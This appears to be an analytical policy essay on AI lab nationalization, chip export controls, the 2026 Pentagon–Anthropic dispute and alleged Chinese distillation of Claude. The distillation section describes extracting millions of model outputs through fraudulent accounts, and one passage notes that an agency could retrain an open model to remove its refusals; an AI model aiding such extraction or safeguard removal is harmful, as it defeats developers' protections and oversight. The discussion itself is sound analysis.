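If g, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, is 3, a training run that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the original run would need about 32,500 H100s for three months and the later run about 3,600. A buyer in the rule's middle group could have imported almost 3,600 H100s in two years without a licence.

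A leader that still has 32,500 chips can use the new methods on all of them. Its three-month run now achieves what would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, so it can probably train a model that nobody else can match. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that developers with the most compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. They want these developers to test for dangers early and governments to prepare defences before the new capabilities spread.

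The performance effect helps a state that is considering a takeover of its AI labs to keep them ahead of a rival's, but it does nothing to prevent misuse, which the access effect makes steadily easier.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

The threefold rate is close to the one Aschenbrenner used in 2024. Later estimates vary widely. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter, giving his own views, collected published figures with error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess for all stages of training together is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues for a much lower rate for the core learning algorithm. Its author, who reports no experience training such models, credits improvements since 2018 with less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30 percent a year, not counting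 the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

The choice makes a large difference to how long a chip quota keeps a capability out of reach:

| Improvement per year | Where the figure comes from | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 5.9 × 10^25 | 19,000 |
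| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,100 |
| 3× | Aschenbrenner | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^24 | 325 |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 4 × 10^22 | 13 |

The best guess is that a buyer could do the run with a fifth of one year's licence-free chip allowance. At the high end, two ordinary servers would be enough.

One reason the estimates differ so much is that data are scarce. Researchers often do not know how much compute went into a model, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Some estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of models, and a few of these give absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. The more elaborate statistical models have weaknesses too. The newsletter's author says that in one of his he assumed every lab had equally good software, and that a critic showed this might make his result as much as nine times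 too fast.

The estimates also measure different things. Some count only changes to the algorithm, while others include better training data. The 2026 essay illustrates this with nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Leaving out cheaper hardware gives a factor of 100, or about 1.9 a year. Counting only better algorithms gives about 1.3 a year.

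How much a follower gains depends on which of these reduces the compute needed. Better data can be easy to acquire if a stronger model produces it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody had to train the teacher first, and a follower without access to a strong teacher cannot save compute this way. Followers also don't benefit from data that a lab buys from human experts and keeps to itself.

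Some improvements also help more at larger scales. In experiments that the newsletter describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. That is a very long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10^18. If the pattern holds, measured efficiency has risen quickly partly because leading labs kept building bigger models. A developer with a few hundred chips would not get the full benefit, and the bottom rows of the table would exaggerate how quickly capabilities reach small groups. The performance effect would be stronger than the access effect.

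### What the controls on China have achieved

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls can delay a competent rival. Suppose controls leave a Chinese lab with a third of the compute it would otherwise have, in line with Aschenbrenner's guess that they tripled its costs. The lab must wait for efficiency to make up the difference, which takes log 3 / log g years. That is one year if efficiency triples annually and a little under six months if it improves tenfold. If the lab also doubles its stock of chips every year, the one-year delay falls to about seven months. The delay is the same for each new capability and grows only if the controls tighten.

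It is hard to measure how much chip controls have delayed Chinese labs, because nobody knows how fast those labs would have moved with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip embargo and that money had never been an issue. He had some reason to exaggerate, but his company did put a great deal of effort into saving compute. But Nvidia had designed DeepSeek's H800 chips to stay just within the 2022 limits, so R1 shows what a Chinese lab could do under leaky early controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, is a better test of the later controls. On cyber tasks, it came out well behind the leading closed models but ahead of any earlier open model. This record is consistent with a delay of some months, or with a smaller delay combined with other American advantages.

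Smuggling is the best documented of several gaps in the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips had all been H100s in one place, they would have been enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. But they went to many buyers, and a lab cannot easily combine chips in different cities for one large run.

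Renting chips is harder to stop than smuggling them because the chips never have to enter China. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained models there on rented servers containing Nvidia chips. To limit such renting, the Diffusion Rule required buyers in partner countries to promise not to rent companies from outside those countries enough capacity to train a controlled model. Cloud companies also had to watch for customers whose parent company might take the trained weights abroad. These provisions ended with the rest of the rule.

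China's own chips are the long-term threat to the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory were meant to keep production low, and by that estimate they were working. But they also guarantee Chinese chipmakers a domestic market, and a growing supply of chips outside American control would eventually make the licences irrelevant.

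### Chips instead of labs

Chip export controls slow Chinese labs, which a US government takeover of American developers would not reach, but they give the government no say over what American companies release. They are therefore a more direct way to keep China behind, and the government can use them without buying or seizing anything. They do almost nothing to secure the military's access to AI, which depends on terms with a domestic supplier.

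Chip control fails soonest at preventing misuse. Once a dangerous capability needs only a few hundred chips, customs officers cannot realistically keep it from every group that wants it, and chips already sold become more useful each year as methods improve. Better methods would also weaken a worldwide cap on compute, though more slowly, since states would have to keep lowering the cap. Running a published model also takes far less hardware than training it did.

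So a state that controls chips still has a reason to want control of its labs, and the two measures can reinforce each other. In the earlier example, a six-month pause for safety research used up a six-month lead. If chip controls added another six months to the lead, the state could take the same pause and still be six months ahead.

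## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the reasons to own a lab

Chip controls do not determine the terms on which an army gets its AI. In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic had a dispute over those terms. The Pentagon first threatened to force the company to supply its models without restrictions, then banned the models.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts of the quarrel in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers and allowed even offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous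 warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

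Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the military's contractors. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

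Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth made two threats against Anthropic and carried out the one that took the government further from owning a lab. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been a clear case of soft nationalization, since Anthropic would have stayed private while the state dictated its terms. The designation he chose instead pushed the company out of military work altogether.

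### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had no good reason to expect sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here". Lin also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

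The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the problem of judges managing how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. The majority thought the company's intentions might well be noble but said that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft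 Henderson dissented, denying that the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

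### Access, or the last word

The Pentagon asked to use Claude without Anthropic being able to veto how it did so. It did not ask Anthropic to stop selling Claude to others, hand over its research or hold back its next model. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in an April post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needed "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". In November Michael was still complaining on CNBC that the terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is longer than the two limits in Lin's account.

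There is a serious case for this demand. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that, in one negotiating meeting, Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a general would understandably dislike having to call a vendor for permission.

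If the government wanted only access, rival suppliers should have been enough, and Hegseth told Amodei as much. Competition among American labs gave the Pentagon a way to get its terms without seizing a lab, and the January order applied those terms to every vendor at once. However, competition also made it easier for the government to punish one lab as a warning to the others, because it could still buy from them. If there had been only one possible supplier, the government would have had to bargain with it or take it over.

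Replacing Claude was slower than Hegseth's remark implied. The military still used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. In November, Michael said that it no longer used Claude for "war activities". A new model needs security tests, approvals and connections to existing software however capable it is, and Anthropic's own clearance had taken a year and a half. A military can therefore depend on one supplier for months even when others sell equally good models, so the delay does not prove that Claude was better than its rivals.

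### A model without a vendor

An open-weight model seems to remove the supplier's veto altogether. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with the weights on its own machines does not depend on a vendor's policy, finances or staff, and concludes that open-weight models, despite their apparent openness, give a state more control than a rented service does.

The obvious candidate is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 in two sizes. Its licence, the standard open-source Apache 2.0, doesn't ban military use. An agency can download the larger version and run it on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, without having to discuss autonomous weapons with OpenAI. The model is also American, whereas Grogan says most of the leading open reasoning models come from China.

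In practice, gpt-oss differs less from Claude Gov than it might seem. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or switch it off, so only the contract enforced the company's two limits. With gpt-oss, the Pentagon would have no contract to break. It could also retrain the model to remove refusals and decide for itself when to replace it.

Those extra freedoms bear directly on the appeals court's reasoning. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. OpenAI could not push updates to a copy of gpt-oss that an agency keeps and modifies itself, but the agency would still have to trust OpenAI's original training or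 test the model thoroughly.

Capability is a bigger difficulty. Grogan writes that open models match commercial ones for most tasks, which may be true of summarizing reports or drafting routine code. But OpenAI compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a small reasoning model released ten months before Hegseth's ultimatum, in April 2025. That age hardly matters for office work, but it can matter a great deal for cyber operations, because defenders with newer models may already have fixed the flaws that an older model can find.

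The government's conduct suggests that it cared about the difference. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company offered it only to selected organizations. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it within weeks, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment". No government could have downloaded an equivalent. A free model thus gives the state some bargaining power and a fallback for ordinary work, but not the capabilities officials want from whichever lab is ahead.

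Relying on open-weight models also leaves the state dependent on developers' decisions to publish them. OpenAI has no duty to release a successor to gpt-oss. An agency that built its systems around gpt-oss could keep using the 2025 model indefinitely, but might have no newer version to upgrade to.

### Electricity and bombers

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2024 that the military could get what it needed from AI without owning the labs. He accepted Aschenbrenner's premises that investment would grow enormously, that it would produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but he denied that a government takeover followed from them.

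His main comparison is with electricity. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on it, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project to monopolize it. Private companies developed most of the supply, and the armed forces became one customer among many. Tabarrok makes a similar argument about steel, explosives, computing and the internet. A state can leave the early steps of weapons production open because it keeps the last few secret. Someone who knows how a power station works still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees far more of their production chain.

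Whether AI fits this pattern depends on how much work remains after a lab has trained a model. Tabarrok used Aschenbrenner's own evidence against him. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent by itself but 14 to 23 percent with Devin, a product that gives a model tools and instructions. If so much of the value lies outside the model, the military can buy the model from a private company and protect its own additions, such as targeting data, plans and classified software.

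The Pentagon's use of Claude looked a lot like this. Anthropic supplied a general model, and the operations and prompts stayed secret even from Anthropic. Unlike a power company, though, Anthropic trains its product to refuse certain jobs. The February dispute arose over a model whose maker had views about its use, and keeping the last steps secret doesn't change those views.

A sufficiently capable model also needs few further steps. Developers have trained into their models much of what users once had to add, such as the step-by-step reasoning of R1-Zero. A model that can plan a project, write the missing software and fix its own mistakes would help a rival reconstruct the steps that remain.

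The earlier arithmetic about a military lead assumed that both sides take equally long to turn a model into working systems. Tabarrok's argument amounts to denying this. If a rival gets an equal model L months later, the state's lead in working systems is

lead = L + (S_rival − S_own)

where each S is the number of months that side needs for the remaining steps. Suppose L is 4, the state needs 6 months and the rival, without the state's secrets, needs 18. The lead is 16 months, and only a quarter of it comes from having the model first. Seizing the lab to protect those 4 months would be a poor use of effort. But if better models cut the remaining work to 1 month for the state and 2 for the rival, the lead falls to 5 months, and 4 of them come from the model. Tabarrok's case against a takeover therefore gets weaker as models approach the AGI that he and Aschenbrenner both assumed.

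It was never a strong answer to misuse. A state can keep its bomber designs secret, but it can't rely on keeping the last steps secret if anyone can get them from the model.

### Public ownership after a crash

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders use the spread of capability to argue for nationalization. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, they argue that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform similarly, which holds prices down. Open-source and Chinese competitors, a few months behind, give similar models away.

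A shorter lag gives a lab less time to recover the cost of training a model. If a model costs $6 billion to train and customers leave as soon as a free equivalent appears, the lab must earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to break even with a six-month lag, and $2 billion a month with a three-month lag. Real customers do not all leave at once, since they also pay for reliability and support, but a shorter lag still makes the training cost harder to recover.

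Schneier and Sanders propose that, if investors gave up on the companies, the government should take them over and split them in two. The research and product teams would become something like national laboratories under congressional oversight. The data centres would become public utilities under local or regional ownership, with strict rules on what they charge. Researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels. The public labs would aim to be useful and give up the race to AGI.

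Schneier and Sanders do not want a monopoly, so diffusion would not defeat their plan by making one impossible. A lab whose discoveries spread quickly captures only a small part of their value, so private investors may pay for less research than society would want. Governments often fund basic science for this reason. A crash would also remove one of the obstacles that Cheng and Katzke saw in 2024, the enormous price of a buyout.

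Yet the same free models make it less clear why the public should buy these two companies. If open models are nearly as good, a government could host them at public computing centres and pay for improvements. Schneier and Sanders mention public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. They answer that OpenAI and Anthropic have remarkably talented staff who keep producing innovations. But some of those people would leave if their pay fell sharply, and a public lab that slowed down too much would soon offer something worse than the free alternative. The case for buying the companies is stronger if open developers depend on them for new methods and model outputs, because the companies' collapse would then slow the open developers too.

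Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, the most any company had raised in a listing. The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, a rise of 17 percent. Published estimates of the company's value ranged from about $1.27 trillion to almost $2 trillion. The share price had fallen back to about $88 before trading opened the next morning, and two days are too short to show whether the business will last. Still, investors paid this much while the Pentagon was blacklisting the company and open competitors were giving models away. Strong sales alone would not answer Schneier and Sanders, who doubt that revenue can cover the cost of running and replacing the models. The listing is a more direct test,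 since their proposal applies only once shareholders stop expecting a return. Price is also an obstacle again, because a buyout of Anthropic would now cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Motives that survive diffusion

Diffusion affects the reasons for taking over a lab in different ways:

| Reason for a takeover | Effect of diffusion | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the capability from rival states | Weakens it | Rivals can get it from developers the state cannot seize |
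| Secure AI for routine military work | Weakens it | The army can change supplier or run an open-weight model |
| Secure an ability that one lab alone has | Leaves it intact for now | No substitute exists until others catch up |
| Establish that officials, not a company, decide on lawful use | Leaves it mostly intact | The dispute is about authority, though rival suppliers offer a way round it |
| Put powerful executives under public control | Leaves it mostly intact | A company can have great influence without a monopoly |
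| Rescue labs that cannot make a profit | Strengthens it | Free models reduce what the labs can charge |
| React to a foreign lab that has caught up | Strengthens it | The news alarms officials, even though a seizure could not restore the lead |

The government could act on some of the remaining reasons without owning a lab. Hegseth tried to settle the question of authority with a contract clause, and he could have compelled Anthropic under the Defense Production Act without taking the company from its shareholders. The Cairo Review expects that if frontier models become central to military operations, the government will demand assured access and a right to override a lab's restrictions, both of which a private company can grant. The clearest reason to buy a lab would be to rescue one that had failed, but that would produce a public lab with many competitors, which is very different from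 the secret project Aschenbrenner forecast.

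## Anthropic's accusation of large-scale distillation

Whether a government wants to rescue the American labs or seize them, it matters how much open developers depend on the labs' models. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy abilities from Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of use.

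### What Anthropic reported

The three companies allegedly took very different amounts. Several of the skills they wanted were "agentic", meaning the model works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
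| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1 percent of the total and MiniMax for nearly four fifths.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and features of the infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, so this move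 is weak evidence on its own.

The post describes this evidence but does not include the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, according to Just Security. OpenAI's complaint makes Anthropic's accusation more believable, though both companies compete with DeepSeek and relied on their own records.

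Anthropic also argued that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that people were therefore wrong to cite those advances as proof that chip export controls had failed. The logs of exchanges might be enough to prove that a company collected millions of answers, but they can't settle this argument because they don't measure how much the company's model improved as a result.

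### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The paper used a large "teacher" network to train a small "student". Its main idea was that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. Shown a photograph of a BMW, a teacher gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the student can learn something about what cars look like from the difference.

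A network computes a raw score z_i for each possible answer i and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that the unlikely answers have more influence on the student. The student learns by minimizing the loss

L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

where p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and q_i the student's, both at the same temperature. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the correct answers are known, Hinton and his colleagues recommend adding the ordinary loss for those answers with a smaller weight. They also multiply L by T², because its effect on the student otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises.

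On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 after learning to match the large one's probabilities. When this training was repeated without any examples of the digit 3, the smaller network still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, once its bias against answering "3" was corrected.

A language model produces probabilities like these for every fragment of text it writes, but a company that sells access to the model normally returns only the text. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open model Olmo, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers therefore cannot train their own model to match the probabilities. They can only train it to reproduce the written answers, which Lambert prefers to call training on synthetic data. In the formula,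 p_i becomes 1 for the fragment the teacher wrote and 0 for every other fragment.

Suppose the teacher is solving a quadratic equation and has three possible next steps. At a temperature of 1, each training step moves the student's scores in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability:

| | Factor it | Complete the square | Guess a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
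| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Push if the student sees the probabilities | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Push if the student sees only "factor it" | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, its loss is 0.87, which would fall to 0.75 if it matched the teacher exactly. It mainly learns to stop guessing. With only the written answer, training pushes hardest against completing the square, even though that is a good method and the teacher's second choice.

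The student can recover the missing information by asking the same question many times. In 100 answers, the teacher would factor about 70 times, complete the square about 25 times and guess about 5 times. On average, these answers would push the student the same way the probabilities would. Text can therefore replace the probabilities, but the student needs many more answers.

### DeepSeek's comparison with reinforcement learning

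The R1 paper contains a direct test of how much a student gains from text. The team took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it in two ways. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, much as R1-Zero had. The other learned to reproduce about 800,000 examples generated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning at all. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

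| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled version scored higher than the version trained by reinforcement learning on every test, and on AIME it closed more than three quarters of the latter's gap to R1. DeepSeek published six distilled models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, about three times as many as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

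The team concluded that distillation is an inexpensive and effective way to improve small models, while reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still work less well than distillation. But it thought that progress past current limits would need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. None of the distilled models in the experiment beat R1 on these tests.

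DeepSeek had an advantage that a rival would lack, because it could read R1's full reasoning. OpenAI and other companies hide most of their models' reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, could learn from the outputs of commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52 and 55 percent after training with worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

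On MATH, which is harder, the student scored 11.3 percent after training on questions and answers and only 12 to 16 percent after training on worked solutions. It had apparently learned to write out its steps, which is enough for arithmetic, without gaining much mathematical ability. In the same experiment, summaries of the reasoning taught the student less than the full text but still a useful amount, so hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

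### What copying leaves to be done

These results fit with how developers describe their work. Distillation is good at teaching a model a way of working, such as reasoning in steps or calling a tool in the right format. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says it helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little data of its own. His example is research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead. A first set of good answers gives the student model a starting point.

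The gains after that come mostly from reinforcement learning, which a teacher's text cannot replace. The student has to produce its own attempts, because training corrects what that particular model tends to do. According to Lambert, producing these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, adds that the real difficulties are building varied tasks and grading the attempts reliably, which a lab must do itself.

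Lambert reports that the makers of open reasoning models have struggled to benefit from the strongest teacher models, and that smaller teachers often work better. Sometimes a teacher's outputs even make the student worse. But students can also surpass their teachers. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Opus for a time, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation inside the company.

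Lambert also estimated that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion used in the comparable stage of Olmo 3's training. He thought that the data they collected could noticeably improve a model, but he considered DeepSeek's share negligible. He did not regard distillation as crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities and doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag.

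The estimate also shows why copying does not remove the need for chips. Even 400 billion tokens would be less than 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train the base model behind R1. A company with all of Claude's answers would still have to pay for training on the other 97 percent, and then for the reinforcement learning. Distillation saves the computing power and human labour needed to create good examples. Lambert calls it "a shortcut to more compute", since the seller's chips generate the text.

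Anthropic's own argument partly supports this. The company says large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls limit copying too. That is a good reason to keep the controls, but it is in some tension with the claim that a distiller gets powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost.

Nor does a follower depend on copying to get started. DeepSeek's team applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before o1, when the web contained no reasoning text from such models. Its AIME score reached 22.3 percent, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary version. That is far below what distillation achieved, but the model had no teacher. The Zyphra essay points out that American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for worked solutions by human experts. China has plenty of experts too, and its author thinks that Chinese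 labs use Claude because it is cheaper and less trouble. (Zyphra also distils, so this is not a neutral view.)

### The White House and Kimi K3

The US government took up the accusation on July 22, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which it had unveiled the week before. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform for the purpose. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

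Kratsios published no evidence, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted. Hamit's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026) reported that Moonshot had not replied by the next day, but that Beijing had rejected similar charges before and credited Chinese research and investment. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, who replied on his own account. He joked that since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

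The dates do not rule out some use of Fable, because any earlier access to it would make the interval longer and a lab can add new examples late in training. But they make it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. Lambert thought it probably had no effect on K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also objected that the government had offered no proof.

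The evidence that Moonshot used some version of Claude is better. Soon after the launch, users shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, then found that the model called itself Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

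This is the closest thing to an independent check, because it does not rely on Anthropic's or the government's records. But a model can also pick up such phrases from AI-generated text on the public web. Lambert thinks training directly on Claude's text is the more likely cause. Even if he is right, K3's use of these phrases does not show which Claude model the text came from or how much K3 learned from it.

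Kratsios's claim about chips may matter more. If Moonshot did obtain GB300 servers, it evidently did not think copying could replace computing power.

### Closing the service

A state could end this kind of distillation by taking over the labs and no longer selling access to their models. This would require the strict form of nationalization, as a secret research project would, because under the softer forms some customers would still collect the models' answers.

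Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon withdraw the API that other companies use to build on its models, because the lab's business depends on it. A government could replace the lost revenue with public money, but the public would lose access to the models, and foreign users would have a strong reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models.

A closed project would benefit the state only if it slowed its rivals more than itself. In the earlier example, American labs led by 6 months, and new security rules cut their pace by 10 percent. If losing access to American models cut the followers' pace by 20 percent, the lead would grow to 7.2 months after a year. If it cut their pace by only 5 percent, the lead would shrink to 5.4 months.

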